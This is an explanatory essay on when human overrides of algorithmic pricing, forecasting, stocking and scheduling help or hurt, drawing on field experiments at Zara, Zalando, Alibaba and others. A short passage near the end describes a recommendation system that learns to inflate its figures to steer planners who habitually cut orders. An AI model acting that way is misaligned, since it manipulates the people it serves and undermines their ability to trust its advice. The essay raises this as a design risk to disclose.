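An American retailer of replacement car parts used a program to flag poorly performing products for removal from its stores. The program forecast demand for each product in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The buyers who stock the stores rejected more than half of its choices and kept those products on the shelves. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the buyers' decisions were better than the program's. Some stores followed the overrides, while a random selection of other stores ignored them. The experiment lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

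Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent for parts in their growth stage, which were new to the market. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline. If growth-stage parts brought in 3 percent of a retailer's profit, allowing overrides only on those parts would raise its total profit by about 0.7 percent.

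The buyers probably had information about new parts that the program lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who orders them from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers see which parts are selling before an independent retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about these sales all the time. An old part has years of sales data, so a conversation with a supplier adds less.

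However, a weak forecast could produce the same pattern, because a program with no sales history may do so badly that almost any sensible guess improves on it. A later experiment at a spare-parts chain gives better evidence that merchants had useful information. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide how much to stock. Profit was 4.92 percent higher than with the algorithm's forecast alone.

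To see what the merchants contributed, write $\varepsilon$ for the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and $\eta$ for the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{var}(\eta)+2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta).$$

Every change adds noise, which is the second term. The third term is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut forecasts that are too high. Leaving aside any general tendency to forecast too high or too low, the changes help only if

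$$\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)<-\tfrac12\operatorname{var}(\eta).$$

So merchants can have real information and still make forecasts worse. In the experiment, however, their changes reduced the variance by nearly 1,770 units. The study's web appendix puts the covariance at −2,065 and the added variance at 2,361, so the merchants removed about 4,130 units (twice the covariance) and added back a little over half of that. They hardly changed the average forecast, so they could tell which products the algorithm had misjudged and were not simply correcting one that was always too high or too low. Their changes cut the average squared error by about 60 percent for growth products but made almost no difference for established products as a whole.

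The tenth of products with the highest total margins accounted for two thirds of the extra profit from the merchants' changes, and the top fifth accounted for 97 percent. For some low-margin products, the changes reduced profit. Among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 79 percent of low-margin products and 82 percent of high-margin ones. They could have skipped much of the work on low-margin products without losing money.

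### Zara's old rule

At the end of each season, the fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and a manager for each country decides every week how far to cut prices. Managers used to divide the remaining stock by current weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also merged price groups so they would have fewer decisions to make.

In 2008 Zara tested a program that recommended the prices with the highest expected revenue. It raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent in a pilot in two countries. Zara then introduced it more widely but left the final decision to the managers. Their bonuses depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations.

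*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that many managers did not follow the program's price recommendations. In the winter 2010 sale, adherence was 61.0 percent in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4 percent where a franchise did. Managers often cut prices that the program recommended leaving alone. Each extra week that the stock would last made them about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, which suggests they were still using the old rule.

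That rule can clear the shelves but reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 600 coats and eight weeks left to sell them. At €40 it sells 50 a week, so it takes in €16,000 and has 200 coats left over. The stock would last 12 weeks at that rate, so under the old rule the shop would lower the price. At €25 it sells 75 a week and clears all the coats, but takes in only €15,000.

The program's screen had prominently displayed the familiar figures on stock and speed of sales. In summer 2011 Zara added the measure that the program was maximizing, clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. Adherence in franchise countries did not change noticeably. A year later Zara also showed managers their own figure for the same week and product group of the previous year, which gave them a way to judge the current one. Adherence in franchise countries then rose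 by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the shops.

Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this was not a randomized experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the countries with Zara's own shops as a comparison, but managers there had helped to improve the screen. The franchise managers who had followed the program least raised their adherence by 15 percentage points, while those who had followed it most lowered theirs by five. Some of this change may be chance, since people with unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average.

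The study also doesn't show how much each departure from the program's recommendations cost. The pilot suggests that following the program raises revenue on average, and the revenue measure had improved by winter 2013, but much else could have changed at a growing fashion chain in three years. If a manager cut a price because a rival had opened nearby, the study would count that as a deviation like any other. Zalando's experiments come closer to measuring the value of the overrides themselves.

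### Blocking Zalando's discounts

Every week, an algorithm at Zalando sets a discount of up to 70 percent for each product in each country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialize in part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further where they disagree. They always propose the same discount for every country because setting thousands of prices country by country would be too much work. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides accounted for about 15 percent of revenue but only 7 percent of profit.

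The researchers, three of whom worked at Zalando, first ranked the overrides by how much they expected each one to raise or lower profit. The company's software forecasts demand at different discounts, so it can estimate the profit at the algorithm's price and at the manager's. For example, a jacket might cost Zalando €50. At the algorithm's price of €80, the software forecasts ten sales a week, for a profit of €300. If a manager proposes €60 and the software forecasts 24 sales at that price, the expected profit is €240 and the override scores −60. If it forecasts 40 sales, the expected profit is €400 and the override scores +100.

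A manager's price can score better than one that an algorithm has optimized with the same forecast, because the algorithm has to respect limits that managers can exceed, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides come from experts who go beyond those limits when the forecast also supports it.

The first experiment covered the worse-ranked half of the overrides, on about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers blocked a random selection of these overrides for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. In the second experiment, which lasted 13 days, they randomly selected products from 650,000 in eight countries and blocked every override on those products, regardless of the override's rank. The table shows the effect of blocking. "Uncertain" marks effects that the researchers could not reliably distinguish from zero.

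| Products compared | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-ranked overrides | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all products, with or without an override | −5.5% | −3.7%, uncertain | −3.6%, uncertain |
| Second experiment: products with an override | −39% | −38% | −13%, uncertain |
| – of these, the worse-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +10.5%, uncertain |
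| – of these, the better-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

In the second experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides cut profit on those products by about a third. A company that looked only at the first experiment might have abolished all overrides and lost these useful ones. Blocking all overrides clearly lowered revenue on the products concerned, but the effect on Zalando's whole range was too small to measure reliably.

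The 237 percent figure represents a modest gain in euros. The percentage is large because the products in the first experiment earned little to begin with, and one of the two groups into which the researchers divided them would have lost money with the overrides in place. In the second experiment, the gain from blocking the worse-ranked half of overrides was much smaller and could have been chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, but the test was precise enough to detect a gain anywhere near the size of the first. The ranking clearly separates better overrides from worse ones, but the profit from blocking the worse ones is less certain.

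Part of the harm came from managers applying the same discount across countries. When their overrides were blocked, prices varied more between countries. A discount that clears slow-selling boots in Italy gives away money in Sweden if they are selling well there. The managers may still be right to cut the price in Italy, but they should not apply the same cut in Sweden.

A permanent block might also work less well than a secret two-week one, because managers who learn that the system discards half of their changes may stop looking for good ones.

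### Planners who adjust demand forecasts

Judging whether a manager's price was better than the algorithm's takes an experiment, because nobody sees what would have sold at the other price. Changed forecasts are easier to judge, because a researcher can compare actual sales with both the software's forecast and the planner's.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined manual adjustments to statistical forecasts, using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

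An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. Staff from marketing, sales, production and logistics typically met to review the software's forecasts and agree on changes. The manufacturers changed 61 to 92 percent of the forecasts, while the retailer changed 8 to 14 percent. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

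| Adjustment | Software's error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 27% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% | 40% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% | 29% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% | 65% |

Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A company that forecasts 100 sales and makes 50 has an error of 100 percent, while one that forecasts 50 and makes 100 has an error of 50 percent. For the manufacturers' upward changes, the median error fell slightly, so a minority of very bad changes raised the average. But the planners were also too optimistic by a measure without this flaw. When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, sales exceeded the software's figure only about half the time, whereas when they lowered one, sales fell below the software's figure about four times in five.

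Under the variance formula, changes are worthwhile only if the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ is below $-\tfrac12\sigma_\eta/\sigma_\varepsilon$, where the sigmas are standard deviations. Changes half as large as the algorithm's typical error need a correlation below −0.25, and changes of equal size need one below −0.5. Small changes therefore need less information to be worthwhile, so their poor record is unexpected. If they still do damage, planners are probably making many of them with almost no information, perhaps because they feel they should change something in a meeting about forecasts.

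The pattern persists even with better software. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million daily forecasts that an AI system made in 2019 for the products and stores of a large European retailer. Planners' large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while their large downward changes were rarer and generally better. On average, their changes did not improve accuracy.

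In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. More often, planners seemed to react to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual bias improved them.

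### Why the results differ

Whether an override helps depends a good deal on whether the manager has information that the software lacks. Car-parts buyers who talk to suppliers can learn facts about a new product that aren't in any sales record. A planner who raises the forecast for an established product because last week was busy is using data the software already has.

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to where people have such information. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which people improved AI forecasts most when the forecast was long-range and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when it was short-range and uncertainty was high. This seems to contradict the result for new car parts. But a buyer can resolve some uncertainty by phoning a supplier, while nobody can know how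 many people will want ice cream on Saturday if the weather is changeable. Before letting staff override a forecast, a company should ask what they could find out that would improve it.

What people are allowed to change also matters. In the first experiment, car-parts buyers overruled the program's decision, and this arrangement lost money. In the second, merchants supplied a forecast and the algorithm calculated the stock, and this arrangement made money. But the two experiments concerned different decisions, so they cannot show that changing inputs is always better than overruling decisions. At Zalando, managers replaced the final price and lost the algorithm's ability to treat each country separately.

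Managers may also have different goals from the algorithm's. Zara's managers wanted empty shelves and fewer decisions, even though their bonuses depended on revenue. Amazon's managers repeatedly overrode staffing software when it clashed with their judgement, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could change a program's advice on which products to stock. When they changed it for company-owned stores, they rejected a product only 7 percent of the time. For independent stores, they did so 37 percent of the time, in line with what the owners wanted, and often rejected products that would probably have sold.

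The evidence is mixed on whether people choose their cases well when they intervene rarely. Zalando's managers changed about 7 percent of prices, and half of those changes were on balance valuable. The retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied changed almost as few forecasts, but its upward changes doubled the average error.

### What counts as a good override

These results all depend on what the researchers measured. Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure, but accuracy alone does not earn a company money. In the 2025 car-parts experiment, merchants added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although their changes did about equally little for forecast accuracy in both groups. A ten-unit error costs more on an expensive part that sells well than on a cheap one.

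Profit can also be misleading if the experiment ends before the leftover stock is sold. Suppose Zalando has 100 winter coats. With a manager's discount, all of them sell within two weeks at €5 above cost, for a profit of €500. Without it, only 35 sell, but at €20 above cost, for a profit of €700, so the override looks like a mistake. If Zalando later has to sell the other 65 at €5 below cost, it loses €325 and its profit falls to €375, which makes the discount the better choice. A 15-day experiment would include the €700 but not the later loss. This matters for Zalando's results because blocking the overrides sharply reduced sales. The leftover stock may have sold well afterwards, but the published results don't cover those sales.

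An override may also help someone whose costs the measure leaves out. The independent store owners in FM magazine's account presumably pay for stock that doesn't sell, while the supplier has already made its money. To the supplier, a cautious order is a lost sale, but the owner may see it as protection against a bad month and has some right to decide how much risk to take.

The choice of products can remove people from the comparison. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day test of a new stock-ordering model at the Chinese retailer JD.com in September 2025. JD.com's managers picked the products, giving priority to those where staff rarely changed the existing program's orders, so that human intervention would not blur the comparison. That makes sense for comparing two algorithms, but it reveals little about products where managers often step in, which they may do because algorithms handle those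 products badly.

The benefit of overrides is hardest to measure when they prevent rare failures. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million, and an error that priced thousands of products at one penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose a company's overrides lose €1,000 in an ordinary week, but in one week out of 200 they stop a fault that would cost €400,000. On average, they gain about €1,000 a week. A two-week experiment would have a 99 percent chance of including no such fault, in which case it would show only the losses. Even a year-long experiment would have a 77 percent chance of including none. Testing more products helps if faults affect products independently, but not if one software update misprices everything at once.

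Selective blocking can make this problem worse, because the score relies on the forecast that the manager may be trying to correct. Suppose a recording error doubles the apparent sales of a boot, so the algorithm keeps the price high. A manager notices the boots piling up and lowers the price. The software uses the faulty forecast to predict that the discount will lose a lot of money, and blocks it. The ranking worked for Zalando on average, but an average over thousands of ordinary overrides is little evidence of how well it works in a case like this.

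A company could reduce the danger at little cost by letting managers go ahead with a blocked change if they give a reason. It could also, again at little cost, let through a small random share of the low-ranked overrides and check from time to time whether they still do worse than the algorithm's prices, which would show when the ranking had stopped working.

The possibility of a rare disaster isn't enough to justify every override, though, because then no evidence could ever count against overriding. Simple automatic limits can catch a price of one penny more reliably than a manager with thousands of products to watch. Managers are more useful for catching faults that nobody anticipated, and a company can record how often they do so.

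## Ways to build human corrections into the system

An override changes one decision but not the model behind it, so a manager may have to make the same override next week. A company can avoid this by letting people correct the model or its data, or by designing the advice around what people will do with it.

### A school that starts too early

Suppose a district has four schools and wants only two start times, 8:00 and 9:00, so that each bus can make two trips. As before, a timetable gets one penalty point per hundred students at the peak and one per minute of average change.

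| School | Students | Starts now | Best timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 | 8:30 | 8:00 |
| South | 400 | 8:00 | 8:00 |
| East | 200 | 8:30 | 9:00 |
| West | 600 | 9:00 | 9:00 |

This timetable has 1,000 students at the peak and an average change of 15 minutes, so it scores 25, the lowest possible score. North's principal then complains that 8:00 is too early. The first five corrections below all move North to 9:00.

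| Correction | What else moves | Peak | In the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change North's time by hand | Nothing | 1,400 | North returns to 8:00 |
| Fix North at 9:00 and solve again | East, to 8:00 | 1,200 | North returns to 8:00 unless someone saved the instruction |
| Add a rule that no high school starts before 8:30 (North and South are high schools) | South, to 9:00, and East, to 8:00 | 1,600 | The rule still applies |
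| Subtract three points if North starts at 9:00 | East, to 8:00 | 1,200 | North stays at 9:00 only while that costs less than three points |
| Correct the data, because 300 of West's students walk to school | East, to 8:00 | 900 | The correction lasts unless the next data import overwrites it |
| Stop using the program | Every school keeps its present time | 800, but buses can't make two trips | Nothing changes until someone restarts it |

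The hand-edited timetable scores 29. Solving again lowers this to 27 by changing the start time at East, where nobody had complained. East would now start half an hour earlier than today instead of half an hour later, so the district should ask its families before publishing the plan. The rule for high schools raises the score to 46 because it also moves South's start time by an hour. The rule makes sense only if the complaint applies to every high school.

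The three-point bonus keeps North at 9:00 only while that start time lowers the rest of the schedule's score by less than three points. If West gains 200 students, the loss rises from two points to four, and the solver moves North back to 8:00.

In the fifth case, North's early start came from an error in the numbers for another school, West. Once someone corrects them, the solver gives North a 9:00 start without any special instruction. The other corrections would have left the error in place.

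General guidance can also work worse than correcting individual decisions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people in a classroom play a stock-ordering game with a language model that used a standard OR rule. On a scale where higher scores mean more profit, people who read the model's recommendation and then placed each order themselves scored 0.534. When the model placed the orders and people could only give it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the 0.482 the model scored alone. People who reviewed each order could step in when, for example, the model failed to account for a lost shipment.

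### Keeping the rest of the plan still

To keep the solver from rearranging decisions that nobody complained about, a modeller can add a penalty for departing from the previous plan:

$$\min_x\; f(x)+\lambda\sum_q d_q(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the usual score, and $d_q(x)$ is 1 if school $q$'s start time differs from the published timetable and 0 otherwise. The average-change term in $f$ compares a plan with today's start times, while this penalty compares it with the timetable families have already received.

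Suppose the district publishes the first timetable and then corrects West's data. The best timetable now scores 24 and the published one 25, so without a penalty the solver would move two schools to lower the score by one point. With $\lambda=0.75$, the penalty adds 1.5 points to the new timetable's score, bringing it to 25.5, and the solver keeps the published timetable. This spares East's families a second change for a small gain, but leaves North with the start time its principal complained about. If the district waives the penalty for North, the new timetable scores 24.75 and the solver chooses it.

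A high penalty preserves old mistakes. The district can see what stability costs by occasionally running the solver without it.

Human-guided search gives a planner finer control over what may change. The planner locks some decisions, frees others, runs the solver briefly, and keeps or undoes the result. With 133 schools and three start times there are about 3 × 10<sup>63</sup> possible timetables, but if the planner frees only ten schools in one neighbourhood, 59,049 remain. The planner can also keep commitments that aren't in the model. If the district has promised East a 9:00 start, locking East and fixing North at 9:00 gives the timetable that scores 29, which is two points worse than without the promise.

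A planner who searches only where improvement seems likely may miss a better plan elsewhere. Here too, a run with nothing locked is a useful comparison.

### Asking for what people know

The manager who knew about the street festival had information that would have improved the algorithm's forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compare two ways of asking for it. A company can ask the manager for a direct forecast, such as how many crates of lemonade the shop will sell. Or it can ask for a private information adjustment, meaning how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of facts it doesn't use. In both cases the algorithm makes the final prediction and uses the manager's answer as one input.

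Asking a manager to adjust the algorithm's forecast, instead of making a direct forecast, avoids one source of error. Let $a$ be the algorithm's forecast and $p$ the effect of the manager's private information. A direct forecast is $a+u+p+v$, where $u$ is random error in handling the data that the algorithm already has, and $v$ is random error in judging the private information. The algorithm can subtract $a$, but it cannot separate $u$ from $p$. An adjustment is $p+v$, which does not include $u$.

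If everything varies independently around zero, the algorithm should shrink the answer towards zero, as in the correction for the optimizer's curse. The variance of the remaining error is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2\,n}{\sigma_p^2+n},\qquad n=\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2\ \text{ for a forecast},\qquad n=\sigma_v^2\ \text{ for an adjustment}.$$

Suppose $p$ has a standard deviation of 30 crates, $u$ of 20 and $v$ of 10. The final prediction is then typically off by about 18 crates if the manager gives a forecast, and by 9.5 if the manager gives an adjustment. If $v$ is 30, because the manager can only guess at the festival's effect, the errors are about 23 crates with a forecast and 21 with an adjustment. A perfectly consistent manager, for whom $u$ is zero, does equally well with both questions. Ibrahim and colleagues prove results with this pattern, and their experiments with students and online workers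 supported those results.

Asking for people's knowledge may also make them more willing to use the result. Kawaguchi (2019) tested this in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week an algorithm chose the products for each machine and then learned from the sales. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers on average didn't follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023). The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but they said the extra work was the main reason they didn't follow the advice, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022). High performers were the most likely to ignore it.

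When the algorithm instead started from the workers' own predictions for new products, some workers followed it, and high performers were now more likely to do so than others. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* likewise found that people preferred a model whose forecasts they could adjust slightly. But advice that starts from a worker's own forecast tends to resemble what the worker would have done anyway, so higher adherence alone doesn't show that the machines held better products. Workers who adopted the advice also avoided the busiest machines, where a better choice of drinks would probably have earned the most.

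### Alibaba's boxes

At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items, with the aim of filling each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages.

Some workers knew that items such as clothes can be folded or squeezed into a smaller box, which the algorithm did not take into account. Others took a larger box because they could not or did not want to follow a complicated packing plan exactly. If packers keep choosing smaller boxes for coats, the company should add foldability to its data. If they keep giving up on tightly packed boxes, better data won't help, because the plan may be correct and still take too long to carry out.

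Sun and colleagues built an algorithm for this second problem. It predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and recommended a larger one from the start. Their two-week experiment in 2018 covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, with orders randomly assigned to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

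Workers using the old algorithm packed about 70 percent of the targeted packages without switching to a larger box, so the new algorithm probably used more cardboard than necessary for many of them. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) says that material costs may rise but that fewer delays save more.

### When the best plan is the wrong advice

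A plan with several steps can fail badly if someone carries out only some of them. Suppose a manager buys from a familiar supplier, accepts deliveries without checking them, and earns €100 a week. A new supplier is cheaper but less reliable. The manager would earn €110 by switching and inspecting every delivery, but €40 by switching without inspecting.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe such a manager's behaviour as a mixture:

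$$\pi_{\text{actual}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{advice}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{habit}}.$$

Each $\pi$ gives the probability of every action in every situation, and $\theta$ is the level of adherence. In the supplier example, a manager who follows each piece of advice with probability $\theta$ earns on average

$$(1-\theta)\cdot 100+\theta\,\bigl[\theta\cdot 110+(1-\theta)\cdot 40\bigr].$$

| Adherence | Average result of recommending the best plan |
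|---|---|
| 50% | €87.50 |
| 80% | €96.80 |
| 90% | €102.70 |
| 100% | €110.00 |

Below about 86 percent adherence, the manager would do better with no advice. The advice leads to a situation that the manager's old habits never produced, and those habits work badly there. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 100 percent, there are problems in which recommending the ideal plan does worse than habit by an arbitrarily large amount.

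Advice that accounts for the adherence level $\theta$ can't do worse than the operator's habit, since the system can always recommend the habit itself. Ordinary methods for sequential decisions can compute this advice. In one example, an operator habitually never repairs a machine as it wears out. Recommending the ideal repair plan did as well as the best advice when adherence was at least 88 percent, but at lower levels it did up to 13.34 percent worse than the best advice for that level.

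If each decision has no effect on later ones, the best advice is the same no matter how often people follow it. Packing each Alibaba package is a separate decision, but switching boxes takes time, and workers reject some recommendations more often than others. The basic formula includes neither effect.

It also treats every departure from the recommendation as habit, although a manager may stay with the old supplier because they have heard that the new one is about to go bankrupt. A system that recommends only the old supplier hides the better plan. A more transparent version would advise the manager to switch only if someone will inspect every delivery. This might also make the inspection more likely, and the manager can still decide whether it is worth the trouble.

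### One tip at a time

A system can also try to improve people's habits. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that searches records of people's decisions for the one short tip that would help them most. Each possible tip has the form "in this situation, do that". Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting perfectly. The program replaces the recorded action with the tip's action wherever the tip applies, adds up $Q^*$ over the records, and picks the tip with the highest total. This favours tips for moments when a different choice matters a great deal over tips for small differences that occur often.

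They tested the tips in a game where players run a virtual kitchen and assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. In one version, with 1,317 participants, all three were present throughout. In a harder version, with 1,011, the chef left after two rounds. Players received the program's tip, the tip that earlier players most often chose, a tip based on how often people's actions differed from perfect play, or no tip.

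After the chef left, the program's tip was to have the server cook twice. This seemed wrong to many players because the server cooks slowly. Players more readily followed the tip from earlier players, which was to have the server cook once. Yet in the last round, 19 percent of those with the program's tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1 percent in every other group. They had also worked out parts of the best strategy that the tip didn't mention. Players told to have the sous-chef plate twice did worse than players with no tip, even though perfect play included this step. They seem to have had trouble fitting it into the rest of their work.

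In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players to follow the program's tip. Adherence in the last round rose by 18 percent, but players saved only 0.4 steps in a game that takes 34 with perfect play. The program also needs a known perfect solution to judge a tip, and real planners rarely work on problems that have one.

At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, suggesting completion dates for cases also worked better than replacing managers with an algorithm to assign them. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The suggested dates, which the researchers assigned to cases separately, raised that share by about 4 points.

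### What a system may learn from overrides

Software could learn from overrides automatically, for instance by using inverse optimization to find weights that explain them. It would then learn people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A system that learned equally from every judge would mostly pick up noise and any biases the judges share. Learning only from the best judges requires a record of how their overrides turned out, and a person with few overrides may have a good record by luck.

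Mistakes can also compound. Suppose a planner adds 10 percent to every order, and the software treats the final order as correct. The next recommendation is 10 percent higher, the planner adds another 10 percent, and after five rounds the order is 61 percent too high. A filter like Zalando's won't stop this once the forecast it relies on includes the error. Learning from actual demand would stop it, but a shop that runs out of lemonade records only what it sold, so ordering too little can make demand look low.

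A system that adapts to people may also start to steer them. If its designers reward it for how often planners follow its recommendations, it can score well by recommending whatever they would have done anyway. Rewarding it for results can teach it to inflate its recommendations. For example, when a shop needs 100 crates and its planner usually cuts orders by 20 percent, the system may recommend 125. If the planner accepts that figure unchanged, the shop gets 25 crates too many, and a planner who discovers the inflation has good reason to cut further. Designers should therefore tell people when a recommendation allows for their expected reaction, and show the unadjusted figure beside it.

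Recorded reasons help a company decide what each override should change:

| Reason for the override | Correction | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| "Half of West's students walk" | Correct the data at its source | Check that the next import keeps the change |
| "Building work at North until June" | Fix North's start time, with an end date | Remove it in June |
| "Teenagers need more sleep" | Add a rule or change a weight, with approval from someone responsible for all the schools | Compare the benefits with the effects on other schools |
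| "This packing plan takes too long" | Simplify the plan, or include packing time in the objective | Measure whether packing gets faster |

A busy planner may pick the first reason on a menu, so reviewers should compare stated reasons with what happened afterwards. Before a correction becomes permanent, they can run it on past cases to see what else it would have changed. They should also examine some recommendations that nobody overrode, because West's faulty data would have given North an early start even if its principal had never complained.

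## When people and algorithms together do better than either alone

Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone. Without it, a company might do just as well by leaving the work to the algorithm or to its planners, and would save the time and money needed to build people's corrections into a system. Complementarity is a higher standard than helping the person. An algorithm that raises a planner's score from 50 to 65 has helped, but if it scores 70 by itself, involving the planner lowers the score by 5 points. Where the law or company policy requires a person to decide, the gain over the person alone is still the more useful figure.

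### A group can gain when none of its members does

Baek and colleagues distinguish complementarity for a group from complementarity for an individual. Write $y_{\text{AI}}$ for the algorithm's score, and let a bar mark an average over people:

$$\text{group gain}=\bar y_{\text{together}}-\max(\bar y_{\text{alone}},\,y_{\text{AI}}),$$

$$\text{gain of person } i=y^{(i)}_{\text{together}}-\max(y^{(i)}_{\text{alone}},\,y_{\text{AI}}).$$

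Suppose four planners work with an algorithm that scores 60. The two weaker planners copy it, and the two stronger ones ignore it.

| Planner | Alone | Together | Gain over the better of planner and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 67.5 | 7.5 for the group |

The group gains 7.5 points, although no planner beats the better of their own score and the algorithm's. The company could get the same gain by automating the first two planners' work and letting the other two work as before. An individual gain requires a planner to combine their own judgement with the algorithm's output and do better than either alone.

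### What 106 experiments found

On average, experiments have not found complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

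The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. One experiment shows both patterns with the same screen and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
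| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a reliable difference.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, but when they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. Only 34 results concerned creation, and that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two types of task was too large to be chance. Creative work may be easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. Approving or rejecting a finished timetable resembles choosing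 from fixed options, while building one in conversation with an optimization agent is closer to creation.

These comparisons use a slightly too strict standard. They measure the human and AI together against whichever scored higher alone in that experiment, and picking the higher score tends to overstate how good that one really is (the optimizer's curse). This matters most when the two scores are close, so it can't explain a result like the hotel reviews, where the AI led by 18 points.

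Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments might explain this. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

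### Ordering stock with a rule, a language model and a person

Baek and colleagues' inventory study, which concerns an OR problem, is an exception to this pattern. A shop decides each period how much of a product to order. It earns money on each sale, pays to hold leftover stock, and loses any sale it can't fill. A score of 1 means meeting all demand without ever holding stock overnight. The OR rule estimates demand from past sales, sets a target for stock on the shelf and in transit, and orders enough to reach it, up to a cap. A language model can order alone, give its estimates to the rule, or order after seeing the rule's recommendation. The researchers compared these methods on 1,320 artificial and real demand histories, a third of which included orders that never arrived.

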